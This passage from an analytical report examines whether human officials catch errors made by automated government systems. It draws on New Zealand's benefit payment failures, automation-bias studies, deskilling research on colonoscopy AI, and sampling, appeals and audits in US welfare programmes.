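While parliament was considering the bill, MSD was already stopping payments it had meant to continue. Under the earlier law, which took effect in March 2026, about 330,000 clients a year must confirm their circumstances or lose their assistance. The ministry did not intend this to affect the Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating costs, for people on the state pension or the veterans' pension, but the law did not include that exception. MSD wrongly suspended the payment for 16,270 people, according to the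 Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026). The most it owed any one person was $301.06.

Winter payments began on 28 April. On 30 April an employee asked why clients affected by the new checks had lost their payments. More questions followed from staff, clients and MPs' offices over the next three months, and each time the answer was that the system was working as the law intended. Senior leaders did not learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August, 105 days after the first question. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* and News Wire's AI-written *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026) give this timeline from the ministry's internal review.

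Officials therefore noticed the problem quickly, which supports the idea that frontline staff can sense when an outcome is wrong even if the software is following its rules. The ministry's reviewer described them as "an early source of insight". But the employee who asked the question could not make anyone answer whether the law itself was mistaken. Colleagues checked each query against the law as a separate case and found that each outcome complied.

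The new law's safeguards might not have caught this error either. A check for legal accuracy would have found that the system was following the law, and a person reviewing a pensioner's complaint would probably have found the same. To catch the error, somebody had to remember what the policy was for and compare that with what the law did. An agency could lose this institutional memory through staff turnover or by failing to ask the right people.

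The ministry also missed an easy chance to fix the gap. The bill that parliament passed on 29 May amended the rules on winter payments for long-term hospital patients, so officials were revising this part of the law a month after the first question about it. They left the gap in place, and in September the review was still recommending a change in the law. The warning apparently never reached the people drafting the bill, though there is no sign that anyone hid it, as officials did with Robodebt.

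### Forms waiting in a queue

A separate failure affected people who had returned their forms. MSD had expected about a third of the responses to need a member of staff, but about 80% did, roughly 2.4 times the planned share, because far more people than expected had changes to report. A routine software update also stopped the emails that told clients they had new letters, so more of them phoned.

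Staff could not keep up, and the ministry suspended some people's payments before processing the forms they had submitted. It later identified 2,460 people on main benefits, who received an average of $390 in arrears, and 11,990 on supplementary assistance, who received an average of $140. Some people were in both groups. Other suspensions ended before the next payment was due, so those clients lost no money.

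The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, had told parliament that no such suspensions had happened. Crimp (2026), in *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out*, reports that Luxon apologised in late August but maintained that his statement had been correct at the time. MSD's reporting systems could not readily show who had been affected, so staff had to go through about 51,000 files one by one. Correction therefore depended on staff who could read a file and work out what should have happened. Staff cleared the backlog in mid-August, and by 10 September MSD had restored the payments and paid the arrears. This was much faster than the earlier cases, though the sums were smaller and the ministry did not dispute that it owed them.

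People disagreed about whether automation was to blame. Menéndez March, an opposition MP, blames both automation and the rushed law in *Greens call on Upston to front up over welfare cuts* (2026). But the Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) describes the episode as a law change "processed by real people" and presents automation mainly as a future danger.

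The union's description fits most of the work. According to Work and Income's *Confirming your circumstances*, software processes online forms that report no change, and staff handle paper forms. The ministry's statement on the review does not specify whether software or staff imposed the suspensions. New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) shows that software suspends two benefits for children's carers who miss the deadline, but it has done so only since 1 July, after the trouble began.

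A human check before each suspension would have helped some people more than others. An official who opened the file of someone in the backlog might have seen that the form had arrived, although a simple rule against suspending anyone whose returned form was waiting to be processed could have protected the same people. In a pensioner's file, the official would have found no form, and the law required the official to stop the payment.

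The union also blames job cuts. The Public Service Association's *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026) reports that MSD has lost more than 700 roles, almost 10% of its workforce, and argues that the errors would not have happened without the cuts. This argument is more convincing for the backlog than for the winter payments. Extra staff could have processed more forms, although a forecast that inaccurate would have strained the old workforce too. For the winter payments, extra staff would not have written the missing exception into the law. The ministry attributes the backlog to its own forecasting and does not mention the cuts.

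Staff also make mistakes without automation. Waatea News' *FOOD HELP FAILURE* (2026) reports that in September the ministry acknowledged wrongly refusing some requests for emergency food grants because staff had assessed them using incorrect information.

The annual checks may also be detecting a problem that staff missed. If four in five people who replied had changes to report, many of the ministry's files were probably out of date. Regular, partly automated reviews could find such changes sooner than caseworkers who wait for clients to call. This is a good argument for the policy, even though the ministry introduced it badly.

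### Who can notice, object and repair

| | United States | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an error | Claimants, field office and phone staff, the inspector general | Clients, frontline staff, reviewers who check a sample of entitlements |
| Contest it | Claimants through appeals, members of Congress through a much smaller SSA office | Clients through a review by a person, MPs' offices, the Privacy Commissioner through consultation on the standard |
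| Correct it | SSA's claims and payment staff, or Congress if the law is wrong | MSD's staff, or parliament if the law is wrong |

Both countries still have people in every cell of the table. The cuts are most likely to weaken the cells that depend on frontline staff, because these staff both hear complaints early and repair the files. An inspector general or a reviewer of sampled cases can find errors that staff missed, but usually months later. Clients can notice a missing payment at once, as pensioners did in New Zealand, but they are much less likely to notice that a benefit has been slightly too low for years.

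### What would show that detection has weakened

New Zealand has a baseline from before its 2026 law. RNZ's *Almost a quarter of beneficiaries being paid incorrectly* (2024) reports that MSD checked a representative sample of clients in 2023–24 and found it had assessed 77.6% of entitlements correctly, down from 82.7% the year before and against a target of 95%. The ministry blamed complicated cases and the number of computer systems staff had to use. Because accuracy fell before the law, a further fall would not by itself prove that automation was responsible.

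If MSD checked 1,000 cases a year, it could detect another five-point fall, because the difference between two years would have a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points. It would need bigger samples to compare automated decisions with those made by staff, or one benefit with another. It would also have to keep the same measure. RNZ's *Fifth of beneficiaries paid too little, MSD survey shows* (2024) describes a separate survey, which found that four in ten people were not getting the right amount.

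But accuracy can rise while staff catch a smaller share of the errors. Suppose reviewers re-examine 1,000 decisions and find 200 wrong, of which staff had already spotted 80. The next year they re-examine another 1,000 and find 150 wrong, of which staff had spotted 30. Accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%, but the share of errors that staff caught has fallen from 40% to 20%. The annual benefit reviews could have this effect if they brought files up to date while fewer officials looked at them. To find out, the ministry would need to record who first noticed each error and when.

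SSA would need the same kind of record, with separate results for questions the phone AI answers and questions staff answer. Federal personnel data could also show how many field office and payment staff have more than two years' service, making the loss of experience easier to compare with the farm research agencies' losses. Ideally, SSA would compare offices that lost many experienced people with similar offices that lost few. If both groups caught about the same share of errors, that would count against the third step of the argument. If the offices with heavier losses caught a smaller share, the argument would have better support than any of the past cases gives it.

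Appeals are harder to interpret because a lower reversal rate might mean either better decisions or fewer people with good cases managing to appeal. To distinguish the two, both agencies would also have to publish the number of appeals and how long people waited.

New Zealand's 105-day delay is a simple baseline for judging how well staff warnings reach senior leaders. MSD has promised to carry out the review's recommendations, which include closer monitoring after a change takes effect. If the next question about a faulty rule reaches senior leaders within a few weeks, MSD will have become better at using what its staff notice, even with fewer staff.

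## Experiments on whether officials notice a wrong algorithm

Agencies seldom record a mistake that an official stopped in time, so researchers can rarely tell from past programmes what share of a system's errors its staff caught. They can estimate this share if they know which outputs were wrong and can see what officials did with each one. Many of their studies test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. This bias can lead an official to act on a false alarm, or to overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it.

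### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence comes from a software fault in a working agency. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call screeners decide which reports the county should investigate, and since August 2016 software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The county later discovered that its database had been returning zeros for some of the information behind the scores, so a family with a long history of contact with the authorities could look like one with none.

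De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, treated the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the score each call should have had and compared it with the score the screener saw. They excluded calls without a score and calls where screeners had no real choice, such as reports of sexual abuse, which the county must investigate. That left 11,802 referrals.

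Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those that should have shown a higher score and only about 30% of the rest. Screeners who followed the software blindly would have investigated both groups at the same rate.

Screeners also resisted some scores that were too high. If the software scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation. Screeners and supervisors still sent only 66% of these calls for investigation, and only 57% when the high score was a mistake. At lower scores, screeners showed much less sign of recognising when a score was too high.

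The investigations that followed suggest that the screeners chose well. When they sent on a call whose score of 11 to 15 was too low, social workers opened a case for the family more than half the time, compared with 15% of the time for the other calls in that range.

These results don't prove that anyone noticed that a score was wrong. A screener who ignored the software would also have investigated more of the underestimated calls, because those families really were at higher risk. But screeners as a group did not ignore it. After the software was introduced, they investigated 71% of the calls whose correct score was high enough to require a supervisor's approval, up from 58% before, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at around 45%. They seem to have used the score as one piece of evidence among several.

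De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners' access to other information was crucial. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still showed a family's true history with child welfare services. They also knew how to read those records, because they had learned the job before the software existed. The study does not show whether screeners hired later would do as well.

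The screeners corrected many individual decisions but apparently did not discover the fault, while the software went on producing wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners might have discovered it if the software had displayed the information it was using. The screeners' good judgment may even have helped to hide the problem, since nobody has a reason to complain about a wrong score that leads to a sensible decision. An agency that relies on staff to catch errors would also need to collect and examine the cases where they overrule the software.

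The fault was fairly mild, and most scores were correct or nearly correct. It is less certain how screeners would have coped with a system that was usually wrong, or with one whose errors also appeared in the records they used to check it.

### Advice that matches what people already think

Experiments can control what people see, though the decisions are imaginary. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The first experiment, with 605 people, found no sign that participants followed the algorithm more readily than the expert.

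The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Whether the advice came from software or a person made no significant difference.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. It found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may reflect that period more than how officials generally behave, and their alertness could fade.

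These experiments compared trust in software with trust in human experts, which is a narrower question than whether people notice bad advice. Someone who accepted every wrong prediction from both sources would show no automation bias on this measure.

*‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with Dutch police officers, found that they were similarly selective. The officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where or how to police. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuition, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Such officers could stop a recommendation that seems absurd to them, but they would probably miss an error that confirms a prejudice and might reject good advice that challenges one. In the Dutch benefits scandal, some officials already suspected families because of their nationality, so they would have had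 little reason to question a score that supported their suspicion.

Whether officials catch an error can also depend on its direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low. A benefits official under pressure to save money might instead look harder at overpayments than at underpayments.

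### The case against relying on human review

Many laws assume that an official who checks an algorithm will catch its mistakes. Green (2022) compared 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world with the research in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restricted decisions that software makes alone, often by giving people a right to ask for a human review afterwards. Fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion. The other seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defined the word precisely.

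Green concludes that most of the evidence contradicts the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People find it hard to judge how accurate a prediction is, and they often reject good advice and accept bad advice. For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants, and many were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

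The usual remedies for automation bias do not work well either. Training people and telling them to verify the output do not eliminate it. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong advice more, even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

Green also objects that human review can protect the people who chose the system from blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. By the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that if an algorithm needs constant correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

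Green acknowledges the Allegheny study, in which staff overrode many errors. Its results may differ from the rest of the evidence because officials can correct a wrong fact more easily than they can improve an uncertain forecast. Nobody can know whether a particular defendant will miss a court date, so a judge who overrides a sound forecast will often make it worse. The Allegheny screeners had better facts than the software, as does a caseworker who has a claimant's payslips when the program averages a year's wages. Michigan reversed 85% of the fraud findings its software made alone and 44% of those that went to an investigator. This fits the explanation only loosely, since the cases differed in other ways.

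If this is right, officials are more useful for checking the information a system holds about a person than for second-guessing its forecasts. They also need the authority to act on what they find, which many officials in Michigan and Australia lacked.

### Officials who use language models

The findings of these studies are mixed. All of the studies used scores, forecasts or short recommendations, so applying their findings to officials who work with language models is an inference.

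The research Green reviewed suggests that a language model's fluent explanations could make a wrong answer more convincing. But a written answer also gives an official more to check than a score does. If a draft letter cites a regulation that does not exist, the official can discover this by looking it up.

Lawyers do not always check what AI models write for them. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes a New York case in which a lawyer was punished for filing a brief containing material that a model had made up. It also cites 2024 tests in which leading legal research tools gave false information in roughly 17% to 33% of their answers. Current models are much more capable and probably make fewer such mistakes. But rarer mistakes may be harder to catch, because someone who has approved a hundred sound drafts has less reason to check the next one.

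The greatest difference from Allegheny may be what the official reads. The screeners did well partly because they could open the original records. A caseworker who reads only a language model's summary of a claimant's file lacks the information that would expose an omission. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised a version of this problem when they considered showing screeners the data behind each score. Seeing the data might have revealed the fault to screeners, but it might also have persuaded them that they no longer needed to look at the original records.

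Researchers could test whether access to the full files helps caseworkers notice a model's errors. They could plant errors in the model's summaries, give some caseworkers only the summaries and others the full files as well, and count how many errors each group found. They would also need to limit the caseworkers' time, because a caseworker with forty cases to finish by the end of the day may never open the full files.

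### Why supervising a machine can wear away skill

Even if officials can catch errors today, they may lose the ability once software does most of their work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the reasoning in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants and aircraft.

Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over is often harder than routine work because the machine is by then in an unusual state. The person also has less practice than before. Skills fade without use, and people learn how a process works largely by controlling it and seeing the results. People are also bad at watching for rare events over long periods.

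The first generation of supervisors can draw on their experience of doing the job by hand, as the Allegheny screeners did, but their successors will not have that experience. So the more reliable the machine is, the more an organisation may have to spend on training people for its rare failures.

Such deskilling is part of the second step of the argument about public administration. Bainbridge's account of the next generation supports the fifth step, that lost skill is slow to rebuild. Her reasoning is convincing, but it does not show how quickly or how much skills fade.

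### What happened to doctors who used AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Clinics record how often each doctor finds at least one, so they can measure any decline. AI tools can highlight possible growths on the screen while the doctor works.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The tool was then on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had been in practice for almost 28 years on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

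Before the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), or about 60 fewer patients per thousand, with a margin of error from 16 to 105. The decline remained after adjustment for differences between patients.

Several things make the result less certain:

- The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without it, so something else may have changed between autumn and winter.
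- Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men. Age and sex both affect how many adenomas a doctor can find.
- The study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, as Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out. Shorter examinations could lower the detection rate.
- The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

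In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against attributing the decline to AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

A newer trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its percentages cannot be compared directly with the Polish ones.

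| Share of patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the researchers removed the tool and adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start.

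Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors may search less actively while they are used to AI help, then recover once it is gone. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that people's eyes moved around the screen less when AI was running. A decline within three months in doctors with decades of experience also looks more like a change of habit than a loss of knowledge.

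But the Norwegian trial is not strong evidence that AI is harmless. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall of about five percentage points. AI did not help them find more polyps, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and ordinary practice over nearly two years could have hidden some deskilling in this group.

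Two other studies are mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though growing experience could again have masked a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies. That study covered only six doctors, but it suggests that software can sometimes teach a skill as well as replace it.

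Nobody seems to have made an equivalent measurement for caseworkers. Doctors search a moving image under time pressure, while a caseworker can reread a file, so any effect could be quite different in size. The Polish doctors also still performed every colonoscopy themselves. A caseworker may no longer see the routine claims that software decides, which is closer to what Bainbridge had in mind.

An agency could run a similar test fairly cheaply. It could switch its software off on random days, add some files with known errors, and see whether caseworkers found fewer of them as the months passed. It would need a comparison office that had not adopted the software, to rule out other causes of a decline. It would also have to test new recruits separately, because experienced staff might keep finding errors that their replacements would miss.

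### Can public records show who notices failures?

If officials lose the ability to notice errors, failures might last longer and eventually become public scandals, or they might stay hidden. Niu argues for the second possibility in *The Chancellor Trap*, published in February 2026. The title refers to imperial China, where the emperor kept the right to decide but his ministers controlled which documents reached him. Niu thinks AI systems that select, summarise and draft what officials read could gain a similar power. A government that handles its work smoothly through software might absorb failures internally, so that the public seldom hears about them.

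To test this, Niu compared ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures from the media and other public sources, showed whether each country had at least one recorded incident in a given year. A United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1, measured how digitised the administration was. The main model is:

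Probability of a recorded incident = country effect + b × last year's online service score + c × year

The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as size or press freedom. The model therefore tests whether a country became less likely to have a recorded incident after its own online services improved. The year term accounts for a general trend in AI incidents.

Niu estimates b at −1.004, with a standard error of 0.498. A rise of 0.1 in the online service score goes with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident, but this result is significant only at the 10% level. In a second model, which estimates odds, the same rise goes with a rough halving of the odds, and the result is significant at the 5% level. However, that model can use only the six countries that had incidents in some years and not in others. Digitisation had no clear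 relationship with the number of incidents per head.

This evidence is weak. The main model has only 80 observations from ten countries. The United Nations publishes its index every two years, so many of the yearly scores must be repeats or estimates. The database also covers AI failures of all kinds, so a self-driving car crash would count as an incident even though it shows nothing about whether a benefits office can detect its own mistakes.

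A larger problem would remain even with better data. Niu accepts that the figures cannot show whether a government has fewer failures or conceals them. Suppose two countries each have ten faulty systems, and in each a newspaper exposes one, so each has one recorded incident. In the first country, officials caught the other nine early. In the second, they caught none, and the other nine continue to operate.

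Niu points to Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal as examples of harm that built up quietly in highly digitised states. These cases only partly fit the theory. Robodebt was in the news within months of its full launch, and officials had warned about it earlier. Norway's error stayed out of public view longer, even though officials made the decisions themselves.

Public records therefore cannot be used to measure whether officials noticed a failure. They mostly show when a failure became news, which depends on journalists, courts, victims and the agency's own openness. In Allegheny, for example, screeners had been working around the fault case by case, and outsiders could study it only because the county chose to disclose it, which De-Arteaga and colleagues say few organisations do.

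## Other ways to find errors: samples, appeals, auditors and AI checkers

News reports and incident databases reveal a failure late, if at all, but an agency can also look for its own mistakes. This is a serious objection to the five-step argument. An agency may not need caseworkers to notice odd files if it has a few skilled reviewers checking random cases, judges hearing appeals, outside auditors, or software that reads every decision. If these methods work, it could lose most of its caseworkers and still find its errors, perhaps sooner than before.

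### How many files reviewers need to check

Reviewers choose the cases for a quality-control sample at random, so the sample can include people who never complained and files that looked normal to everyone who handled them.

The sample size depends mainly on how common the errors are. If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that one random file is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n files are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one wrong case, reviewers must bring that second figure down to 5%, which gives:

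n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If reviewers recognise only half of the wrong cases in front of them, p/2 replaces p.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Files needed if reviewers recognise every error | Files needed if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2 | 6 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Michigan later reversed 85% of the fraud findings its software had made alone, so a reviewer who checked two of those files at random would probably have found a false one. If only one case in a thousand were wrong, the reviewer would have to check 2,995 files to have a 95% chance of finding an error. At half a day per file, that would take one person nearly seven years.

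A few reviewers can find gross failures, and finding rare ones takes many, but in either case someone has to know the right answer. In Norway, reviewers who trusted the welfare agency's circulars would not have recognised any of the wrong decisions about stays abroad, however large the sample.

A reviewer whose sample includes a wrong decision also has to work out why it was wrong and whether other files share the cause. Every large agency makes some mistakes, so a reviewer who finds one in 299 files may put it down to a typing error.

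### Sampling in US food aid

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food, has one of the larger sampling systems. According to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*, state agencies review about 50,000 cases a year, and the department then re-reviews about half of them. Reviewers interview the households and check their circumstances against several sources, so they could catch an error that the caseworker's file would not show, such as earnings recorded in the wrong month.

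The national payment error rate in fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion (USDA, 2026). This rate can't be used directly in the formula above because it measures money and adds overpayments and underpayments together.

Federal rules also require states to sample households they have refused, suspended or cut off (eCFR, *§ 275.10 Scope and purpose*). In fiscal 2024, reviewers found a fault in 43.81% of these cases, ranging from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia (USDA, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, 2025). Many of the faults were late or unclear letters. In fiscal 2023, when the overall figure was 44.5%, the decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases (USDA, *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*). That is still a lot of wrong refusals, and a random sample of 17 files would probably include at least one.

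Only one of the two samples affects how much a state pays. As early as October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to cover between 5% and 15% of their benefit costs. That rate covers only households that received benefits, so wrongly refusing a family does not raise it. A state under pressure to lower its rate could become stricter and wrongly refuse more families.

States also have a reason to understate their own errors. In fiscal 2017, three state agencies settled federal claims that they had falsified their quality-control data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*. The department's second review provides some protection, but the new penalties make cheating more tempting.

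### Why federal sampling did not stop MiDAS

Unemployment insurance has a similar system, Benefit Accuracy Measurement, which covers about 24,000 paid claims a year nationally, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity*. Most states check at least 480 paid weeks of benefit a year, and the ten with the smallest workloads check 360. Each state also checks at least 150 refusals of each of three kinds. The department's *Supporting Statement B* describes how state investigators contact claimants, employers and others to verify the facts. The improper payment rate for unemployment insurance fell from 21.52% in 2022 to 13.14% in fiscal 2025, according to the department's *Improper Payments Historical Information*.

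The annual sample sizes were the same in 2013, when Michigan started using MiDAS, its automated fraud system. So the state was supposed to be doing roughly what the objection recommends while MiDAS was accusing tens of thousands of people of fraud. The federal rules point to several possible reasons why this didn't help, but they don't show which mattered most in Michigan.

The main sample checks benefit weeks as the state pays them. If MiDAS decided in 2014 that someone had cheated in 2010, it was years too late for investigators to draw that payment for the sample.

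The sample of refusals was a better place to look for errors, but it may have missed many of the accusations. It used the definitions in the U.S. Department of Labor's *ETA 9052 Nonmonetary Determination Time Lapse, Detection Date*, which excluded overpayment notices about "uncontested earnings" found by matching records. MiDAS found its cases by matching records, and many people never replied. If Michigan counted silence as not contesting, the sample would have excluded some of its notices. This is an inference, and it can't be the whole explanation, because states were supposed to include formal fraud findings.

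Even the findings that did count could have been too rare to notice. If MiDAS fraud findings made up 1% of the refusals in a group, and 85% of them were wrong, a sample of 150 would contain between one and two false findings on average, with a 28% chance of containing none. Rare cases could also be missed in a separate review, in which large states scored at least 50 decisions of each of two broad types every quarter. In a footnote to its 2012 handbook for that review, the U.S. Department of Labor warned that uncommon kinds of case "may not be sampled for quite some time".

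Reviewers whose sample included a false finding might still have passed it. The handbook required the agency to gather the facts or make a reasonable attempt, and an unanswered questionnaire could look like one. Reviewers might also have accepted averaged wages, because states did not yet have the general ban on them that appears in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation*.

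Investigators also struggle to hear from claimants. In the 2023 reporting year, they had no interview with the claimant in 43% to 57% of the refusals they finished investigating, depending on the type of refusal. They can often get the missing information from employers and records. But if a claimant who has been paid doesn't return the investigators' questionnaire, that can affect her eligibility, which is uncomfortably close to the rule that caused so much trouble in Michigan.

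Meanwhile, the federal government was pressing states to recover more money. NELP's *Protecting Workers Caught in the Rush to Recoup* (2015), slides from a workers' rights group, describes a federal pledge to cut improper payments from about 12% of benefits to 9.8%, with closer oversight of "high risk" states. Benefit Accuracy Measurement estimates the dollar value of wrong payments but not of wrong refusals.

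These priorities may explain why nobody acted on a warning sign that was visible without sampling any cases. MiDAS detected about 27,000 supposedly fraudulent claims between March 2014 and March 2015, five times the usual number, according to The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan’s jobless benefits program*. That increase would alarm someone looking for false accusations, but a manager with a target for recovering overpayments could see it as success.

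Michigan could have avoided most of these difficulties by separately sampling the decisions its software made alone. Sampling can therefore replace much of what caseworkers notice. But somebody has to decide which cases to sample, and a sample designed to find overpayments will not reliably find false accusations.

### Who appeals, and who gives up

Appeals have an advantage over samples because the person who objects usually knows her own circumstances better than any reviewer. But the cases that reach a judge are not random. People are more likely to appeal if they can find a lawyer or have a lot to lose, and someone who has received too much has little reason to complain.

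Carolyn Hayes appealed a fraud accusation in Michigan and won. She told WDET that nobody from the agency came to her hearing, and that the judge found she had not committed fraud. Until autumn 2015 the agency re-examined only cases in which someone had appealed, according to the congressman Sander Levin, quoted by The Hill. The state then argued that state law barred it from reopening cases more than a year old. Federal officials replied that the limit did not apply, because Michigan had been breaking federal law when it made the accusations, and the state risked losing $100 million in funding.

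An agency could make much better use of the appeals it does receive. Suppose judges normally overturn 30% of its decisions and then overturn nine of the first ten made by a new system. If the new decisions were no worse than the old, and similar people appealed, this would happen about once in 7,000 times. Those ten appeals would be ample reason to stop and investigate. In Michigan, judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they heard, and the state later reversed about 70% of the findings nobody had appealed. The appeals exaggerated the error rate but correctly indicated that it was high.

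Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that reviews of automated decisions should fix both the outcome and the rule behind it. Australia's welfare department fixed only individual outcomes when it obeyed tribunal rulings on Robodebt cases but kept averaging income in other cases. Appeals can also fail because judges make the same mistake as the agency, as the highest Dutch administrative court did for years.

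### Ombudsmen, auditors and public registers

Ombudsmen and auditors can look beyond one person's case, and they do not report to the managers who chose the software. They have often found what an agency missed or hid. Canada's auditors estimated how many Phoenix paycheques were wrong when the pay department had no figure.

Auditors and ombudsmen tend to find errors late, and they depend on what officials tell them. Michigan's auditors published their findings after the agency had turned off automated fraud decisions. Australian officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt, and he cleared the scheme. An outside body would be harder to mislead if it had its own lawyers and statisticians and could draw files at random instead of relying on officials' answers.

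Checks inside government can be just as intermittent. The six German officials interviewed for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* said oversight started when a project began or changed, and they did not generally treat it as continuing after approval. Some said teams reduced the scope of their projects before approaching the compliance unit, which could veto them. Six interviews in one country are thin evidence, but this pattern would leave a gap after approval, when a system can still go wrong because, for example, an employer changes how it reports wages.

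Several governments, including the Dutch and the British, publish registers of the algorithms they use. Journalists and lawyers can learn from a register that a system exists, and sometimes who is responsible for it. A register would have added little in Michigan or Australia if it had recorded only that software compared benefit claims with wage records. If it had also recorded that the software averaged wages, or treated a missing reply as fraud, an outside lawyer could have objected before the first letter went out.

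### What an AI checker could add

The most ambitious alternative is to have AI check the automated decisions. Current language models can read a whole case file, recalculate an entitlement and compare a decision letter with the regulation it cites. They can do this for every case, which greatly helps in finding rare errors.

If an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and 100 of them are wrong, a random sample of 2,995 files would contain about three wrong decisions. A checker that read every file and recognised 60% of the errors would find 60.

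Software might also detect patterns across files that no caseworker could, such as the extra checks on Dutch parents of foreign descent. A simple search for people with identical wages in 13 consecutive weeks would have found some of the cases in which Michigan had averaged wages. A language model might even have helped in Norway if someone had used it each year to compare the agency's circulars with the European regulation, which would have cost almost nothing. On this view, staff were never very good at noticing errors, and an agency that replaced their instincts with systematic checks would find more errors than before.

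This is a strong case, and it probably holds for many errors that have a definite answer. It is weaker in three situations.

The first is when the checker raises too many false alarms. If the checker in the example also flagged 2% of the correct decisions, it would raise 1,998 false alarms along with the 60 errors it caught, and staff would have to open about 34 files to find each error. Britain's Carer's Allowance system also produced alerts, and investigators left more than half of the cases unexamined. An official who has dismissed thirty false alarms in a row may also be inclined to dismiss the next alert.

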